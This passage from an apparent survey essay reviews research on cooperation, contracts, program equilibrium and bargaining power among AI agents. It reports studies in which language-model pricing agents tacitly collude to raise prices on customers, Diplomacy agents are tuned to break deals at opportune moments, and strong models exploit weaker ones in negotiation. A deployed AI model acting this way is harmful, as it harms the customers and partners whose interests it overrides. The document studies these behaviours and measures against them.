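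Agents can also commit in advance to the kind of reward sharing behind the self-interest level, as in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023). If each player in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and gives its partner the rest, cooperating with a cooperator brings 3 and defecting brings 5*s*, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating brings 5(1 − *s*) and defecting brings 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.8. Both players must therefore give away more than 40% of their rewards for cooperating to be better whatever the other does.

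The shares don't have to be equal. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward between itself and the others, using weights it learns for its relationship with each of them.

Sharing rewards has one practical advantage over a fine, because nobody has to decide which actions count as defecting. But an agent that has promised to give away 40% of its reward is better off keeping it all, so the promise still has to be enforced.

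### Deals in Diplomacy

Players can promise actions instead of payments. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied such promises in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn, then move at the same time. Although they are rivals, they gain from coordinating because one player's army can support another's.

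In this study, a contract restricted what two agents could do on the next turn. In one version, a pair could agree only to peace, meaning not to attack each other. In the other, agents proposed exact moves for both of them, and a deal required both to choose the same proposal. The agents simulated the next turn with and without a deal and looked for deals that benefited both.

When the agents always kept their deals, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. When they could make only peace deals, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

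The researchers then introduced agents that could break deals. These agents assumed their partners would keep their deals, and chose whatever move was best for themselves. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against deal-breaking. Some agents refused all further deals with any agent that had broken one. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game trying both to win and to reduce the deal-breaker's chance of winning. When most agents were sanctioning agents, they won more often than agents that freely broke deals.

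A more careful deal-breaker was tuned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the others could do little to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and still won slightly more often than the sanctioning agents, by 1.7% with peace deals and 1.0% with deals on exact moves. In the few games where it broke a peace deal, it did so around turn 82 on average, and those games averaged 101 turns.

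Punishment can therefore make deals fairly reliable without an outside enforcer, but it works poorly near the end of a game or against someone who has become too strong to punish. Punishing also lowers the punisher's own reward, so sanctioning agents may learn to stop punishing or start breaking deals themselves.

### Contracts negotiated by language models

Language models can both write and accept the terms of a contract. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Under the contract arrangement, each model proposed a set of payments, and the models voted on the proposals. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

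| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records that include partners' earlier partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with records of each partner's own games | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that chooses moves for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, every arrangement except the first can support full cooperation among selfish players, though the proof for the simpler records uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. The differences between those five therefore reflect how well these models used each one.

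In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested different forms of contract. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for each other's later steps. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

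In one version, the players negotiated which squares to pay for, and software transferred the chips automatically. In another, a separate language model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the software and 46% with the language model as judge. Players with the looser agreements judged by the language model proposed fewer further deals, often because they thought the agreement already covered what they needed.

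Agents can also make rules for a whole group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The programs can fine an agent for catching too much or remove it from the group. When the fishery could no longer support everyone, the agents readily drafted rules to remove members but almost never passed them.

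### Programs that read each other

Software agents can commit themselves in a way that people cannot, by showing one another their code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

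*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two CliqueBots get 3 each. CliqueBot defects against a player who submits any other program, and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

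*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that this solution is brittle because both players have to submit exactly the same program. Renaming one variable would make two otherwise identical programs defect on each other.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this problem. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. This seems circular when DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

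Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. Let *P* be the claim that both copies cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if *P* has a short enough proof, *P* is true, because each copy will find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that whenever a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. The copies therefore find a proof and cooperate, provided they search far enough.

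CupodBot, a more trusting program, does worse. It cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect, which makes it DupocBot with the two moves exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to show that the two programs must make opposite moves when they meet. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that do this could go on forever. One solution is for each to cooperate without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its move. If the probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports that the original version of this method is hard to extend beyond two players. With a shared source of randomness, an improved version can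 support the full range of cooperative outcomes. Programs of this kind also cooperate with proof-based ones, so players don't need to agree on a method beforehand.

All this requires players to see the code that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. The recognition signal in the Melting Pot contest has this weakness, because a rival could copy the opening sequence of turns and brushstrokes in *Territory* and then attack.

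Language models can read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed revealing names and comments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

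Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin game like *Coins*, and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where more successful types spread, purely selfish agents took over in the coin game, but cooperative agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma.

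This is weak evidence for program equilibrium because the programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could also cooperate by reciprocating earlier moves. After the first revision, they relied less on reading each other's code.

### Objections to adding contracts

A contract works only if an enforcer can observe what it covers. In *Clean Up*, the software tracks who removed each patch of pollution, but enforcers elsewhere may miss violations. If an enforcer catches a lone defector in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* only half the time, the fine has to exceed 4 instead of 2 to deter defection. At a 10% detection rate, it has to exceed 20, which may be more than the defector has. Researchers could add such detection errors to a game and test whether agents choose larger fines.

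Contracts also don't cover everything. An agreement to pay for cleaning doesn't stop the cleaner from zapping other players in the orchard. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player on boards where each player needed help with two. Players could make further deals to cover the rest, so a useful test would let them renegotiate.

A contract can raise the players' total payoff and still be unfair, as with the signing fee that leaves one player with 1 and the other with 5. Under contracts in *CoopEval*, one Gemini 3 Flash agent averaged 114% on a scale where universal defection is 0% and universal cooperation is 100%, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. An agent can exceed 100% only if its partners get less. Limiting the size of transfers would reduce these differences, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that it may also reduce the total. Letting several agents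 propose contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because they may choose contracts that strengthen their bargaining position rather than maximise the total.

The most direct objection to adding contracts to Melting Pot is that they could remove the dilemmas it was built to test. With a fine above 2 for defecting, even a purely selfish agent cooperates in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, so its cooperation doesn't show how it would treat a partner without a contract.

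But agents would still have to agree on the contract. Tewolde and colleagues point out that if everyone rejects contracts and defects, no agent gains by being the only one to change its behavior. Agents would also have to decide how to share the gains and what to do about a stranger who won't sign. Researchers could keep the original games, add versions with contracts, and use bots that refuse fair terms, accept any terms, or demand most of the gain.

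## Unequal power and harm to outsiders

In the contract experiments, the player who proposed the terms could claim most of the gain, because its partner could only accept or refuse. The proposer had power, meaning control over another player's options or rewards. Power differs from ability. A fast worker is more able than a slow one, but a manager who can set their pay or dismiss them has power over both.

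Melting Pot's games contain little power in this sense. In most games with a beam, every player has one, so nobody has a monopoly on punishment. Even the games with unequal roles don't let a player set another player's pay or stop that player from leaving.

### Outside options

Power can also come from needing an agreement less than the other side does. Suppose two players can share 10 if they agree on a split. Each has an outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed that the players choose the split that maximises the product of their gains:

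(*x* − *d*₁) × (*y* − *d*₂), where *x* + *y* = 10

Here *x* and *y* are the two shares, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the outside options. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the players waste nothing, players in identical positions get equal shares, the outcome doesn't depend on the units in which each player measures its payoff, and removing a split the players would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

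In this example, the rule gives each player its outside option plus half of what remains. If neither player has an outside option, each gets 5. If the first player has an outside option worth 4 and the second still has none, 6 remains, so the first gets 7 and the second gets 3.

A player can therefore gain by making the other's outside option worse. If the second player could destroy the first player's option, the split would return to 5 each, and the second player would gain 2 without producing anything. An employer who threatens to blacklist anyone who quits uses this kind of power.

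In the *Fruit Market* experiments, some farmers earned more when thick walls stopped their neighbours from trading elsewhere. But the researchers built those walls, and the farmers could not cut off one another's alternatives themselves. The two kinds of farmer also had equally good fallbacks, because each could harvest its favourite fruit slowly.

Agents don't always use a strong position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), language models bargained as buyers and sellers with strong or weak outside options. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices. Models in the GPT-4.1 series, for example, opened at $235,000. The models also tended to concede more when their position was strong than when it was weak. The players with better outside options also had less time pressure, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

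### Making the only offer

The Ultimatum Game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, is the simplest case of one-sided control. A proposer suggests how to split 10 units, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer would keep nearly everything. In experiments, people typically offer 40% to 50% of the total, and responders often refuse offers below 20%, giving up money to punish an unfair offer.

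Now suppose the responder gets 4 if it refuses. A selfish proposer needs to offer only slightly more than 4. Under Nash's rule, a player with the same outside option would get 7, so the right to make a single final offer is worth about 3 to the proposer.

An agent may play one side of such a game well and the other badly. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o was hard to beat as the responder in an Ultimatum Game, but as the proposer it won less often than the older GPT-3.5. A test of how agents handle power therefore needs to have them play both sides.

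In a leader–follower game, one player commits to an action and the others respond to it. If a *Chicken* player could visibly commit to hawk, its partner would do best to choose dove, so the leader would get 5 and the follower 2. The leader gains because it can narrow its partner's choices, not because it has any special skill.

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, describes learning agents in a game of this kind. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. A planner set their tax rates and redistributed the revenue. The researchers rewarded the planner for productivity and equality. It improved the trade-off between the two by 16% over existing tax policies, even though workers learned ways to lower their taxes. The planner had great power over the workers' incomes but no incentive to exploit them.

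*When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a principal–agent experiment in which language models acted as employers who couldn't observe an employee's effort. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often chose bonuses that relied on trust.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

People who let AI agents bargain for them may be at a disadvantage if the other side has a better agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and a Claude agent that negotiated trades of their real belongings without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting either Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

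Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with weaker agents hardly noticed that they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who can't tell that their agent is doing badly have little reason to replace it. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the price gaps may not carry over to other markets.

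In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared strong and weak agents bargaining over cars, electronics and property. The strong agent was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. The table shows how prices differed from those reached when DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, using 39 products that every pairing traded.

| Weak model | Price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 |
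|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% lower | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% lower | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% lower | 1% higher |

These figures understate the sellers' losses, because the goods' cost stayed the same and the whole fall in price came out of profit. Some weak buyers paid more than the list price, often after a seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary.

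The stronger model does not always get the larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Alibaba's best Qwen model is highly capable, but it kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

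The weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations with each other, and the strongest models never did. Yet 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced came from how patient the instructions told each side to be, which also determines the split in Rubinstein's bargaining model. Tests that only match strong models with weak ones mostly measure ability, because either side can still walk away.

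### Collusion against customers

A group can also have power over outsiders that none of its members has alone. When all the sellers in a market collude, customers cannot get a lower price elsewhere.

The example in the table uses the standard market model from the experiments described below. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

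| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 34 | 34 | 73 |
| 1.65 | 1.93 | 41 | 19 | 84 |

If both sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns about 50% more than under competition. But each is tempted to undercut the other, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperation harms their customers, who pay more and buy less.

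Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would collude without instructions to do so. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each price the seller could charge after each set of recent prices. After every round, the program updates the value it has just used:

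new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next round)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest value and sometimes tries one at random.

The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. They could communicate only through prices. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Collusion decreased with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

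The punishment is important evidence because high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programs without memory, which could not punish anyone, restricted their output even more than programs with memory. Their own programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which casts doubt on whether companies could use them this way in practice.

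Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the fact that its competitor was also a program.

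The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned the agent not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore aggressive options and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the warning about profitability led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

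To find out why, they searched the agents' notes and found some that warned against starting a price war. They then restarted the runs from earlier points, replacing an agent's own notes with such a warning, and the agent set its price 0.039 higher on average. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so avoiding a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

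Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the warning about profitability, but in only 29% of runs with the instructions that mentioned undercutting. The evidence that wording affects pricing is therefore stronger than the evidence that language models generally tend to collude.

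Garra also tried three remedies. Warning the agents in their instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging them expected damages made overcharging less profitable and brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set random prices had the largest effect.

Sellers can also collude by staying out of one another's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products between them. They avoided a damaging contest, as neighbours in *Territory* do when they settle on a border, but the models' customers lost the benefit of competition.

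### Why the main score misses harm

The price-setting programs punished a defector and then forgave it, much as Melting Pot's *Prisoner's Dilemma* scenarios encourage agents to do. Whether such cooperation is desirable depends on its effect on everyone else. The main score does not measure this effect, so focal farmers in *Fruit Market* could raise their score by colluding against the bots.

Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures that could reveal such harm. The background players' average return can show whether the newcomers have made them worse off. The inequality of the background players' returns can show whether the harm or benefit falls mainly on a few of them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the newcomers' effects on the background players, which are bots, may indicate how the newcomers would affect people.

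Suppose four bots normally earn 10 each. If newcomers reduce every bot's return to 7, the average falls by 3, but equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient, as before) stays at 1. If they instead take 8 from a single bot, the average falls by only 2, but equality drops to about 0.81. Researchers need both measures to distinguish a small loss for everyone from a large loss for one victim.

The bots' returns can fall even when the focal players do nothing wrong. In *Running with Scissors*, the focal players can win only what the bots lose. In *Commons Harvest*, even a careful harvester leaves fewer apples for the others. A fair comparison would put more bots in the focal players' places and measure how much the original bots then earn.

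The bots' rewards may also be a poor guide to what people would want. Agapiou and colleagues trained some bots to pursue goals other than the game's rewards, such as cleaning the river whenever others do. Such a bot may earn little even when visitors are considerate.

Both measures also include only the players in the game. In the pricing experiments, a formula that turns prices into sales takes the place of customers, so there are no customer returns to average. *Fruit Market* is better for detecting collusion because its customers are players. A scenario could place several focal sellers among bots that need to buy from them, and researchers could report the buyers' returns alongside the sellers'.

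### Testing more than obedience

One objection to adding a hierarchy is that it might test little besides obedience. If a worker loses 1 unit of reward by following an order, and a manager can fine it 10 for ignoring the order, any competent reward-maximiser will obey. A high score would show that the agent had learned about the fine, but not that it could judge whether an order was reasonable.

The test would be more informative if the worker could leave. Suppose a manager and a worker together produce 10, the manager decides how to divide it, and a worker that quits gets 4. A worker that accepts 2 is too obedient, while one that refuses 5 gives up 1 unless its refusal wins better terms later. With several workers, each would also have to decide whether to join others in refusing.

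Focal players could take the manager's place too. The main score would then reward them for paying as little as the workers would accept, so researchers would have to report the workers' returns as well. Researchers could also use some worker bots that accept any pay and others that quit when treated badly. An agent that pays fairly only when its workers can leave is responding to their power rather than caring about their welfare.

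Version 2.0 already has most of what designers need to build such a game. A substrate's reward function can depend on every player's actions, so one role could have an action that sets another player's pay. Designers could also create one worker role with a good outside option and another with none, and vary the balance of power by changing the list of roles instead of the map.
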